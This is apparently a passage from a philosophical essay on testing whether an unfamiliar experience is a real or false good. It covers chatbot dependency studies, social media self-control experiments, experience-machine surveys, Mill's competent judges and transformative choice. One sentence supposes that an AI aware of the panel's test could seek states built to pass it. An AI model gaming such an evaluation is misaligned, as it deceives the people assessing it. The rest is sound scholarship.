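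The effect of warmth itself is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the *number needed to harm*. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk, so warmth raised the risk by about 4 percentage points. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that roughly 21 per cent of users of the cold versions and 25 per cent of users of the warm ones showed the pattern. For people who had a warm version and also discussed their emotions, as users of companion apps do, the number needed to harm was 11, or an extra 9 percentage points.

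The warm chatbot therefore shows the suspicious pattern on all three measures, but weakly. Participants had brief daily conversations with an open model from 2024, and because Kirk and colleagues paid them and fixed the schedule, they could not show wanting by using the chatbot more. Still, the trial shows that wanting and liking can diverge measurably in ordinary adults within a month. As with the gull chicks' rods, more was not always better. A setting of +0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while people found +1 off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3, fairly close to the peak.

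Some people describe much stronger effects. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, in which users described relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives. They were drawn in by getting exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. Some escaped into role-play, some depended on a simulated companion, and others could not stop asking questions. The last group matters to an objective list theorist because curiosity normally leads to something on the list. We cannot tell from these entries how common any of this is, because Shen and colleagues searched for people who already thought they might have a problem. Critics also still doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition.

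### Would people choose less in advance?

Economists can test for unwelcome wanting without measuring pleasure, by checking whether people would choose less of something if they could decide beforehand. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried this with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (*Digital Addiction*, 2021).

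One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. Using less now evidently made it easier to use less later, as we would expect if use was a habit.

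A second random draw let some participants set daily limits that took effect the next day and that most of them could not immediately override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and still had them in place in the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who expected to be happy with their choices the next day would have no reason to pay to restrict them.

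The 22 minutes understate the problem, because overusing the apps one day strengthens the habit of overusing them the next. Allcott and colleagues modelled both effects and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31 per cent) less a day. The estimate relies on simplifying assumptions about demand. The participants had also volunteered through social media advertisements during the first year of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so people without that guidance would probably have used the feature less.

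*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports wide variation around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The payments raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues also stress that people can overuse something and still gain a great deal from it. They put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The experiment is evidence against the last 48 minutes of a day's use, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

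Their most useful idea for judging an unfamiliar state is to distinguish engaging features from addictive ones. Both keep people using a product for longer, but after experiencing an engaging feature, people would allow themselves more of it in future, whereas with an addictive one they would choose in advance to have less. People can only limit themselves in advance if they foresee their weakness. Participants underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent on average, even after a reminder of their recent use. A false good that changed people more deeply might leave them with no wish for a limit.

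### Products that users would pay to abolish

People may also keep using something because everyone around them does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this among more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. On average, students needed $55 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, or $47 to deactivate Instagram, while everyone else carried on. But when asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own, TikTok users would pay an average of $24 to make it happen, and Instagram users $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

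The two answers differ because the students were comparing the product with different alternatives. Let *u*(1) be the value of using TikTok when others use it, *u*(0) the value of staying off it when others use it, and zero the value of life when nobody uses it. The payment needed to quit alone is *u*(1) − *u*(0), which was $55. The value of having TikTok exist is *u*(1) − 0, which was −$24, so *u*(0) was about −$79. On average, being left out for four weeks was $79 worse than being on a campus without TikTok, so students spent time on TikTok to avoid a harm that TikTok itself had created.

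Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, which do little to exclude people who don't use them. Students still valued the apps' existence, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the social media results. Nieman Lab reports that 57 per cent of Instagram users would prefer a world without Instagram, while only 4 per cent of map users would prefer one without digital maps. Three-quarters of the Instagram users who wanted it gone mentioned a fear of missing out as a reason for staying, and 10 per cent mentioned addiction. Among TikTok users who wanted TikTok gone, a third mentioned a fear of missing out and 34 per cent mentioned addiction.

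The dollar figures come only from people who agreed to take part in a deactivation study, who made up 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram one. Students in the Instagram study also thought the mass switch-off was only about 45 per cent likely to happen, though those who thought it more likely were more in favour of it. Wanting to abolish something also does not make it worthless, since a shy student might gladly see every party on campus cancelled and still be better off for going to them.

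Still, the experiment undermines a common argument for a new practice, that people would demand a lot of money to give it up. The same researchers note in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people without its product. People can be caught in this kind of trap without any craving or lapse of self-control, so a panel that looked only for addiction would miss it.

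### When growing use reflects a growing ability to enjoy

Rising use is not always a warning sign, and music is the classic example. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, note that the more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. They explain this without assuming that tastes change. In their account, listeners value the appreciation of music, which takes both time and skill to produce, and listening builds the skill. A practised listener gets more from an hour with a string quartet than a beginner does, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. Stigler and Becker call this a beneficial addiction. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the next unit of euphoria takes more of the drug.

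The two can look alike from outside, as an example with invented numbers shows. A beginner who listens for two hours a week gets one unit of enjoyment an hour, or two in all. With practice, an hour yields two units. Because each unit now takes less time, the listener wants six units and so listens for three hours. A heroin user who takes four doses a week gets one unit of euphoria from each, or four in all. After a while, a dose yields only half a unit, and the user settles for three units, which now take six doses. Use has risen by half in both cases, but the listener's enjoyment has tripled while the heroin user's euphoria has dropped by a quarter.

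Stigler and Becker draw an unusual test from this. As each hour of listening yields more enjoyment, the listener spends more hours only because demand for enjoyment rises strongly in response. As each dose of heroin yields less euphoria, the user takes more doses only because demand for euphoria hardly falls. When people seem addicted to something and it's unclear whether it does them good, Stigler and Becker suggest raising its price. A large drop in use points to a beneficial addiction and a small drop to a harmful one. The test is attractive because it relies on behaviour alone, but it can mislead. Patients also keep buying a medicine they need when its price goes up, and some need larger doses over time.

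Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the idea into a general model in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. A person's satisfaction depends on current use, *c*, and on a stock of past use, *S*, which grows with each use and fades with time. A habit is beneficial if a larger *S* makes people better off and harmful if it makes them worse off. In either case, a person is potentially addicted when using more today leads to using more tomorrow, which requires past use to increase the value of the next unit. This effect is separate from whether the habit is beneficial or harmful. A cigarette is worth more to a smoker than to someone who has never smoked, yet the smoker may be worse off overall. So how eagerly people take the next dose doesn't show whether the habit has improved their lives.

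By this definition, people can become addicted to work, religion, jogging and one another as well as to drugs. Becker and Murphy expect only harmful addictions to produce tolerance, meaning that the same amount satisfies less as past use builds up. A panel can look for tolerance by dividing enjoyment by time spent.

Their boldest claim is that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts take the future into account and pursue stable preferences. The phone experiment counts against this. Participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began, and anyone planning ahead would have started cutting back early to make the paid reduction easier. They correctly predicted that the habit would persist, yet they cut back in advance by only 12 per cent of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for forward-looking users. People who consistently carried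 out their plans would not need to pay for limits either. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) proposes instead that mechanisms such as attention can drive behaviour independently of preferences, which fits the cocaine users and their supposed placebo much better.

These objections don't defeat the music example, because it doesn't require listeners to plan. Rising use alone doesn't show whether a practice is good or bad, and neither does falling enjoyment. Training your ear can make a mediocre concert less enjoyable, and someone learning the violin may have a miserable first year. In such cases a panel would have to look for growing skill, for example by checking whether the listener now hears things in a piece that a beginner misses.

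### Intense enjoyment without craving

The main gap in the test is a state that people enjoy intensely and steadily without craving it. Suppose a device gives its users two hours of deep contentment every evening. They rate it 95 out of 100 on the first day and on the hundredth. They never ask for a longer session and can skip one without distress. They see no need for a daily limit when offered one, and they would not pay to have the device withdrawn from everyone. The device passes the test because wanting hasn't outgrown liking and nobody regrets using it.

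The contentment could still be a false good if it also stops its users from minding a bad marriage or a job they once meant to leave. Their sleep, health and income might hold steady, and they would say that life was going well. The test detects states that work by making people want them more. It would miss a state that acts directly on enjoyment, or on people's sense of how their lives are going, because a panel would find no gap between wanting and liking.

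If wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, somebody could in principle raise one without the other. Berridge's team did increase liking in rats that sought nothing. Some meditators also describe bliss that they can leave without craving, so liking without craving may also be a feature of a real good. An AI that knew about the test would have an obvious reason to look for states that fit it.

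### What the closeness programme has yet to show

The figures for the closeness programme contain one measure of wanting, the rise from one hour a day to three, and one measure of liking, the 184 volunteers who call it the best thing in their lives. The volunteers gave that praise at a single point in time, so it can't show whether their enjoyment has grown, held steady or started to fade. To track that, they would have to rate each session from the beginning. If an hour is now more rewarding than it was in the first week, they may be getting better at closeness, as listeners get better at music. They have developed tolerance if they now need three hours to feel what one hour used to give them.

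Use also doesn't fully measure wanting, because the volunteers may just have had spare time. The panel could test how many tedious forms a volunteer will fill in to earn an extra half-hour, and whether that number rises. To measure benefit, it would need records of sleep and work, and reports from relatives and friends who don't take part.

A comparison group is essential. About one in five people who used a cold chatbot showed the dependency pattern, so about 42 of the 200 volunteers might show it even if the programme were no more engaging than that chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign another 200 people to spend the same hours in groups of four without the sound, light and guided attention. Even then, the number of people showing the pattern would typically differ by about eight between the two groups by chance alone, which is as large as the effect of warmth that Kirk and colleagues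 found. With groups this size, the panel could detect a strong tendency to dependency but would probably miss a mild one.

Volunteers who are reluctant to break up their group may still want fewer hours, so the panel could let each of them privately set a limit for the next day. If most chose one hour, that would suggest they regret the other two. The panel could also ask how much they would need to be paid to leave on their own, and how much they would pay or accept for all four to stop together. A volunteer who wants £500 to leave alone but would pay £50 to end the sessions for the whole group is staying to avoid being left out or letting the others down.

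The volunteers might do well on all these measures. They might enjoy each hour more than the last, set no limits, sleep soundly and want the programme to continue for everyone. The panel could then stop suspecting an ordinary addiction, but it still would not know whether the four people in a session had become close or only felt that they had.

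## Whether the experience must answer to something real

The volunteers in the closeness programme believe that three other people understand them. If that belief were false and they never found out, they would lose nothing they could notice. Robert Nozick devised the experience machine to ask whether people in that position lose anything at all.

### Nozick's argument

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain to create the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two. While inside, they don't know that none of it is happening. Everyone may plug in, so nobody needs to stay outside for the sake of others. If only how a life feels mattered, people would have no reason to refuse.

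Nozick expects people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain kind of person, and Nozick thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine confines its users to a world that people have made, and many want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thinks this last wish explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs. Some see a drug as a small experience machine, while others see it as a way to reach the deeper reality that the machine shuts out. People could have the same argument about an unfamiliar state of mind proposed by an AI.

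An engineer might try to repair these faults one by one. Nozick imagines a transformation machine that makes its users brave or kind, and a result machine that brings about in the world whatever they would have achieved. He is still disturbed that users would have let machines live their lives for them.

In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, people choose whether to plug in for life, and the machines come from friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy. His best argument uses ordinary deception instead of a machine. Parents would not wish their children a very satisfying life that rested on deceptions they would never detect, with critics who only pretended to admire their work and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful. The deceived husband enjoys his marriage because he thinks his wife is faithful, and he wants her to actually be faithful. Adding a feeling of contact with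 reality would not help, since a machine could supply that too. Nozick does not object to a short visit to the machine, which might teach people something useful for the rest of their lives.

### What people choose

For decades, many philosophers treated readers' refusal to plug into Nozick's experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism, though hardly anyone had counted how many readers refused. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused did not accept the terms of the scenario, worrying, for example, that the machine might not work properly. Another 9 per cent thought that coming out every two years would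 be depressing.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tried a shorter version of the experience machine scenario in 2018, and 71 per cent of participants refused to connect. When they replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, 53 per cent accepted. People who take the pill still see the world as it is, and only their feelings about it change. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they are choosing between pleasure and having feelings that suit their situation, so the higher figure doesn't show that people stop caring about reality when the offer sounds less like science fiction. When the pill instead improved overall functioning, 89 per cent accepted, so few people seem to object to artificial help as such.

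Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates whether they would leave a simulated life, rather than whether they would enter one. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger tells you that because of a mix-up your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Of the students told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. Only 13 per cent did so when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had about 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is about one student.

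De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they are used to, real or not. A later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), also points to risk aversion. But neither can be the whole explanation, because about half of the students who were given no details were ready to leave everyone they knew for a life they knew nothing about except that it was real.

### Status quo bias

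*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines *status quo bias* as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one experiment it cites, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although chance alone should have given about half of them the gift they liked less. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, but fondness is less likely to explain the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Around 60 per cent of each group preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, and fewer than 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

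Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking students about a stranger. In his scenario, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Of the students who read this version, 55 per cent thought the machine would be better for him. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) breaks down the rise of about 40 points since Nozick's version. Removing distracting details added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added 12 more.

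The philosopher Basil Smith thinks people may be holding on to particular friends and places, which is reasonable. Two surveys that Weijers later ran online in the United States fit this explanation. In one, the machine would provide improved copies of people's friends and family, and 42 per cent of 140 people thought they should accept a permanent place in it. In the other, their real friends and family had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of 101 people thought they should accept. People therefore seem to be attached to reality in large part because of the people in it.

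*The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by Löhr, reports evidence that expertise does not protect trained philosophers from these biases. Their answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had ignored the story's terms or added to them. One philosopher refused because "I cannot ignore my husband and son". A panel of experts would therefore need the same safeguards as anyone else.

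### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's remedy applies to proposals to change something that comes in degrees, such as intelligence. They ask people who think more of it would be bad whether less would be bad too. Those who say yes are claiming that the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less, and they need to give a reason. One possible reason is that evolution tuned the amount, as it probably did the size of the heart relative to the body. Another is that changing it would cost too much or be too risky.

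If some members of the panel dislike the closeness programme because they think it would make people too close, they should ask whether people would be better off feeling less close than they do now. If not, they have to explain why the present amount is the right one.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* takes the disruption and risks of change into account. Their example involves a poisoned water supply and a gene therapy that raises intelligence. In a version adapted to closeness, a virus slightly dulls everyone's capacity for it, and the programme exactly makes up the loss. Years later the virus dies out, and people who had used the programme become closer than anyone was before. If it would be absurd to spread the virus again, that is a strong reason to think the extra closeness would have been good in the first place.

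Both versions assume that the programme provides more of something people already have and value, which is what the panel needs to find out. By the same reasoning, a syrup manufacturer could argue that because nobody wants fruit to be less sweet, everyone should welcome something sweeter. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer cases than they think. A new good might be a very large change, or might not lie on any existing scale.

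### Rowland's reply

Life in the machine was also far more enjoyable, which gave Boris another reason to choose it. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) argues that people may think contact with reality is good in itself and still judge that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results suggest that many people do weigh the two, since far more said they would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

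Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy and live equally long whichever life he chose. Of 81 people in an online survey, 73 said he should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that people who thought so would have ticked the two boxes about equally often, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more damaging objection is that Boris gave up no pleasure by living in reality. Somebody who thinks hedonism is 95 per cent likely to be true should still choose the real life, because it has a 5 per cent chance of being better and no chance of being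 worse. Most of Rowland's respondents did say that reality matters in itself, so the result is good evidence that people give truth some weight, but it gives little idea of how much pleasure they would give up for it.

Stories of undetected deception may be better evidence than any version of the machine, because they don't ask anyone to abandon a familiar life. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, blames status quo bias for most refusals of the machine but accepts that Shelly Kagan's story of a deceived businessman seems free of it. The businessman dies content, wrongly believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Readers who pity him may partly be reacting to how badly the others behave.

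### What a refusal is worth

In these surveys, the share of people who chose the machine ranged from under 10 per cent to 87 per cent, depending on how the researchers set up the choice. A panel that described the closeness programme to the public and counted refusals would therefore learn little. People might refuse because the programme would be bad for them, but they might also refuse because they expect the equipment to fail or are used to living without the programme. They could refuse a real new good for either of those last two reasons.

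Suppose 84 per cent of people would refuse a false good and 75 per cent would refuse a real one. If a proposed good is equally likely to be real or false, one person's refusal lowers the chance that it is real only from 50 to 47 per cent. Further refusals add less evidence than they seem to, because people who share a bias tend to make the same mistake.

Once people have joined the programme, status quo bias favours staying. After two months, the volunteers are in much the same position as De Brigard's students, who were asked to imagine learning that they were already inside an experience machine. None of the volunteers has asked to stop, but that may partly be because the programme is now the life they know.

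### A substitution test

Nozick's example of the deceived spouse suggests a test that does not depend on how people react to an offer. The test builds on his remark that people take pleasure in things because they think those things are so, though he did not propose it himself. Researchers would list what people take to be true during the experience, change one of those facts without changing how things appear, and see whether the experience changes.

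During a session, volunteers in the closeness programme assume that three people are present, paying attention and able to understand what they say. Suppose the sessions take place over headsets, and volunteers agree beforehand that researchers may sometimes replace a partner with an imitation and tell them only afterwards. The imitation has the partner's face, voice and manner, and it responds to a volunteer's tone and timing but not to the meaning of the words. After each session, volunteers rate how close they felt to each partner.

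If a volunteer feels less close to their partner after the replacement, without suspecting it, the closeness depended at least partly on being understood. If the closeness ratings hold steady, the programme may be producing the feeling by itself, or the imitation may just be very good. A perfect imitation would preserve the feelings in any friendship, as a skilled liar preserves the feelings in a marriage.

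For comparison, researchers could test the same kind of imitation in ordinary headset calls between friends who have also known each other for two months. To use invented numbers, the imitation might lower ratings of closeness from 80 to 50 in the ordinary calls but only from 95 to 93 in the programme. Volunteers would then be missing something that ordinary friends notice, which would suggest that the light and sound make people feel close to almost anyone.

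The next step is to tell the volunteers which partner was missing. Some may feel cheated, which would show that they cared about the person and could not tell that the person had gone. Others may feel just as close and ask to repeat the session the next day, which would show that they enjoy a feeling that does not depend on having a friend. People can stay attached while knowing the truth, as some users of companion chatbots do.

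The test has practical problems too. Volunteers who know that a partner may be an imitation might hold back in every session, so researchers would need a second group whom they promise not to deceive. Some volunteers may trust their real partners less after confiding in an imitation. Replacing a partner for one evening also cannot test volunteers' beliefs about the future, such as the belief that the partner would visit them in hospital.

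Replacing a partner tests only whether somebody is there. In 1989 Nozick imagined a machine that gives everyone in the tank a matching part of the same illusion. He found this less objectionable than a solitary illusion, but still objectionable. Similarly, four real people could all wrongly believe that they understand one another. To check, researchers could ask each volunteer what a partner was feeling at a certain moment and compare the answer with the partner's own account.

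### Where substitution does not help

Some pleasures, such as a hot bath, involve no belief that researchers could make false. In 2021, Kelly Inglis imagined a more extreme case, a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's without any virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent of the people Inglis surveyed at a Chinese university thought that a future with every sentient being plugged into such machines would be good. The substitution test could not detect whatever the others had against that future.

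The device that gives two hours of contentment every evening is harder to classify. Contentment may include a belief that life is going well, so researchers could test whether bad news changes how content users feel. If users stayed just as content after hearing that a close friend was seriously ill, the panel would have reason to worry. But an experienced meditator might also stay calm, and could still be a great help to the friend.

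Other experiences come with beliefs that nobody can test. Someone might come out of an unfamiliar state convinced that all minds are one, or that time is an illusion. The substitution test can't settle the dispute Nozick noticed over drugs, because researchers can't change whether such beliefs are true and observe the effect.

Fiction is a different problem, because readers value it while knowing it is unreal. Telling a reader who cries over a character in a novel that the character never lived changes nothing. If a publisher sold the same book as a memoir, and the reader then learned that the author had made it up, the feeling might well change. The test should therefore apply to what people believe, not to what they knowingly imagine. De Brigard cites Second Life, an online virtual world in which users find meaning in simulated experiences.

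This exception lets the promoter of a false good avoid the test. The promoter can present the closeness programme as theatre, so that nobody can complain of being misled, but users may still come to rely on it as friendship. For example, someone who calls the sessions theatre but names a session partner as their emergency contact is treating the friendship as real.

### What each theory can conclude

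Suppose a volunteer spends an evening with an imitation, feels as close to it as ever and never learns the truth. A hedonist would say the volunteer has lost nothing, because the evening was just as pleasant. The hedonist may still worry about what happens later, since an imitation can't bring soup to someone who is ill, and discovering the truth might hurt. But if these risks are small, the hedonist should approve, and no result of the substitution test would be a reason not to.

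For a desire theorist, the verdict depends on what the volunteer wanted. A volunteer who wanted only the feeling of a friend's company got it, but one who wanted the company itself did not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward consequence that the minority who want to plug into Nozick's machine would be better off inside it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the usual view that the machine is a problem for hedonists but not for desire theorists. If months of sessions in the closeness programme turned people who wanted friends into people who wanted only the feeling, a desire theorist might have to change the verdict from bad to good, even though their partners were no more real.

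An objective list theorist who counts friendship or knowledge as good will see a loss whatever the volunteer feels or wants. Nozick similarly thinks that a connection to reality matters whether or not anyone desires it. But most objective lists also include pleasure, so the evening still had some value. With enough pleasure, it might even have been better than an evening with a real but dull friend. Some of those who sent Boris into the machine may have thought so.

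The panel can use the result whichever theory its members hold. If the volunteers still feel close to an imitation, the panel can describe the programme to them again as a pleasant state that hardly depends on who else is in the session, and ask how many hours a day they would like. Volunteers who would go back to one hour had been spending the other two on what they mistook for friendship.

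## Whether those who have tried it are reliable judges

Only the volunteers know what the closeness programme feels like, so the panel has some reason to trust their word over an outsider's. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of doing so in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge which is better.

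### Mill's competent judges

Mill writes that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. These people are the *competent judges*, and if they disagree, the majority decides. A fool who thinks a fool's life better than the life of Socrates is not a competent judge, because he has experienced only one of them. Mill sees no alternative to this method, since even learning which of two pains is sharper requires asking people who have felt both.

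The test suits a new good because nobody has to recognize its value in advance. People who had never heard music would see a string quartet as four people drawing horsehair across strings. They could learn that it was worth hearing only by listening or by asking someone who had listened.

Mill considers one pleasure higher in quality than another if people who know it keep choosing it even though it brings them more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Some heroin users also fit this description. Mill partly answers this problem by pointing out that people often choose a nearer pleasure they know is worth less, as when they ruin their health. This gives us a reason not to treat the choices of an addict who longs to be free as evidence in heroin's favour, but his test would still accept the testimony of someone who calmly and sincerely praises a false good.

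Mill saw part of this difficulty. Many people who start out with noble enthusiasms become lazy and selfish as they age, so they seem to prefer the lower pleasures after knowing both kinds. Mill replies that they had already lost the capacity for the higher ones. He calls that capacity "a very tender plant, easily killed", and thinks it dies if people's work and company give them no chance to use it. A competent judge must therefore still be able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure. Some of the volunteers may not meet this condition, because three hours a day in the programme leaves less time for old friends, and they could lose the ability to enjoy their friends' company through disuse.

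It is reasonable to require that judges have the capacity for closeness, but a promoter can abuse this condition by saying that anyone who disliked the programme must lack that capacity. To prevent this, the panel needs to measure the capacity in a way that doesn't depend on which pleasure people prefer. It could ask volunteers to rate an evening with an old friend before they join and every few months afterwards.

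Those ratings would also reveal a second problem, which Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) illustrates with two pills. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. You can have pill A followed by the sorbet, or pill B followed by the ice cream. You will prefer the ice cream whichever pill you take, yet the first option is obviously better because you will love what you eat.

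A false good could win Mill's comparison as pill B does, by making the alternative worse for those who try it. Suppose volunteers rated ordinary friendship at 70 out of 100 before they joined, and now rate the programme at 60 and ordinary friendship at 30. They all now prefer the programme, but if they still use the scale in the same way, they are worse off than before they joined.

### Who gets counted

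The 184 enthusiasts are 92 per cent of the 200 volunteers, but those 200 are only the people who signed up and stayed. Suppose the organisers had invited 1,000 people to a trial session, of whom 500 declined and 300 came once and never returned. The enthusiasts would then be 18 per cent of those invited and 37 per cent of those who had tried the programme, far short of the "almost all" that Mill asks for.

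The lower figures aren't the right ones either, because people who declined have no experience of the programme, and one session may be too little to judge it by, just as one evening would be too little to judge string quartets. Still, the panel should find out why the 300 left. They may have needed more practice if they were bored, but if they enjoyed the session so much that it frightened them, they may have noticed something the enthusiasts missed.

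If most of the people who declined the programme did so because they already had close friends, then the volunteers are lonelier than average. A volunteer who had no close friends can compare the programme only with loneliness and so, like Mill's fool, knows only one side of the comparison. The panel should keep a separate count of the volunteers who had a close friend when they joined.

A majority verdict also ignores how much each person gains or loses. In a simplified example of Pettigrew's, 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent value it at 3, and 30 per cent value it at −12. Under Mill's majority rule, parenthood wins by 70 to 30. But its average value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8, so someone who valued a childless life at zero, and had no other information, would do better to stay childless. In the same way, severe harm to a few users could outweigh mild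 pleasure for many.

People also cannot safely assume that an average applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss with an example about childbirth. Suppose half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one does not know that her own chance is 50 per cent. Likewise, people deciding whether to join the programme may not know which of the earlier volunteers they resemble, especially if nobody has thought to record the trait that matters.

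### Paul's vampires

Even if everyone who has tried something recommends it, their testimony may not be enough. In *The Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire, a modern one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed and strength. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you that it is the best thing ever. In a version published by Oxford University Press, they add that they can't really explain it to a mere human.

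Becoming a vampire is what Paul calls a *transformative experience*. It teaches people what being a vampire is like, which they could not have learned in any other way, and it changes their deepest preferences. As a human, you can't work out how good the life would be for you. Your vampire friends can, but they judge it by what vampires care about. Paul concludes that you cannot rationally choose or refuse to convert on the basis of what it would be like. An outsider who finds the closeness programme creepy is therefore in no better position to judge it than one who finds it enticing.

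One reply is that people can know that something is good without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a positive experience that they can't describe, so it is rational to look. Paul objects that people who decide this way defer to others on a choice that should express their own values. Pettigrew answers, convincingly, that other people's reactions are evidence of what one's own would be. But the example assumes too much to settle the panel's question, because it stipulates that everyone who looks has a good experience, whereas the panel knows only that people who come out of the programme say they did.

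Paul proposes that people choose for the sake of discovery. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire should ask whether they want to find out what it is like and who they would become, rather than whether they would enjoy it. This may be a good reason for an adventurous person to join the programme. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't help with a choice between two transformations, and the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that it gives no reason to value one discovery over another. Becoming addicted to heroin would also teach people something new about life and themselves.

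Callard prefers to think of such choices as a gradual apprenticeship. Someone learning about wine starts with only a dim idea of what there is to appreciate in it, and understands more with each step. Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly advised people to approach big decisions through smaller, reversible ones, for example by living together before they marry. This is good advice for trying the programme, provided somebody checks whether people can in fact turn back, because many addictions also began with small steps that each seemed reversible.

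### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew agrees with Paul that people's values can change, and asks whose values should guide the choice. He treats a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self should rely on its own beliefs about what will happen, but should judge each outcome by a weighted average of how much each self would value it.

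In his main example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values the conservation job at 6, and that would not change. She now values police work at 2, but if she joined the police she would come to value it at 18. If she gives her future self a weight of *w*, police work is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which is more than 6 when *w* is above one quarter.

Suppose a volunteer faced the same numbers in choosing between ordinary life, in place of conservation, and the programme, in place of the police. If the programme led its users to value it even more, at 34, the volunteer would only need to give their future self a weight above one eighth to choose it. A programme could therefore be chosen because it makes its users praise it more.

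Pettigrew's safeguard is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. He applies it to Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will later want to keep the money. The younger Fernando should not give in, however badly the older one wants the money, because a more extreme future self also gets less weight. For the safeguard to work in the volunteer's case, the weight would have to fall by at least half when the gain in enthusiasm doubled.

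This protects people against being outvoted by a fanatic they might become. It protects them equally against becoming someone who loves music, because the safeguard depends on how far their values have moved, not whether they have improved. Paul raises a different objection, that Pettigrew treats people's future selves as strangers. The method is still useful for someone who trusts the forecasts of how each self will value its life, but the panel doesn't yet know whether high future ratings would reflect a good life.

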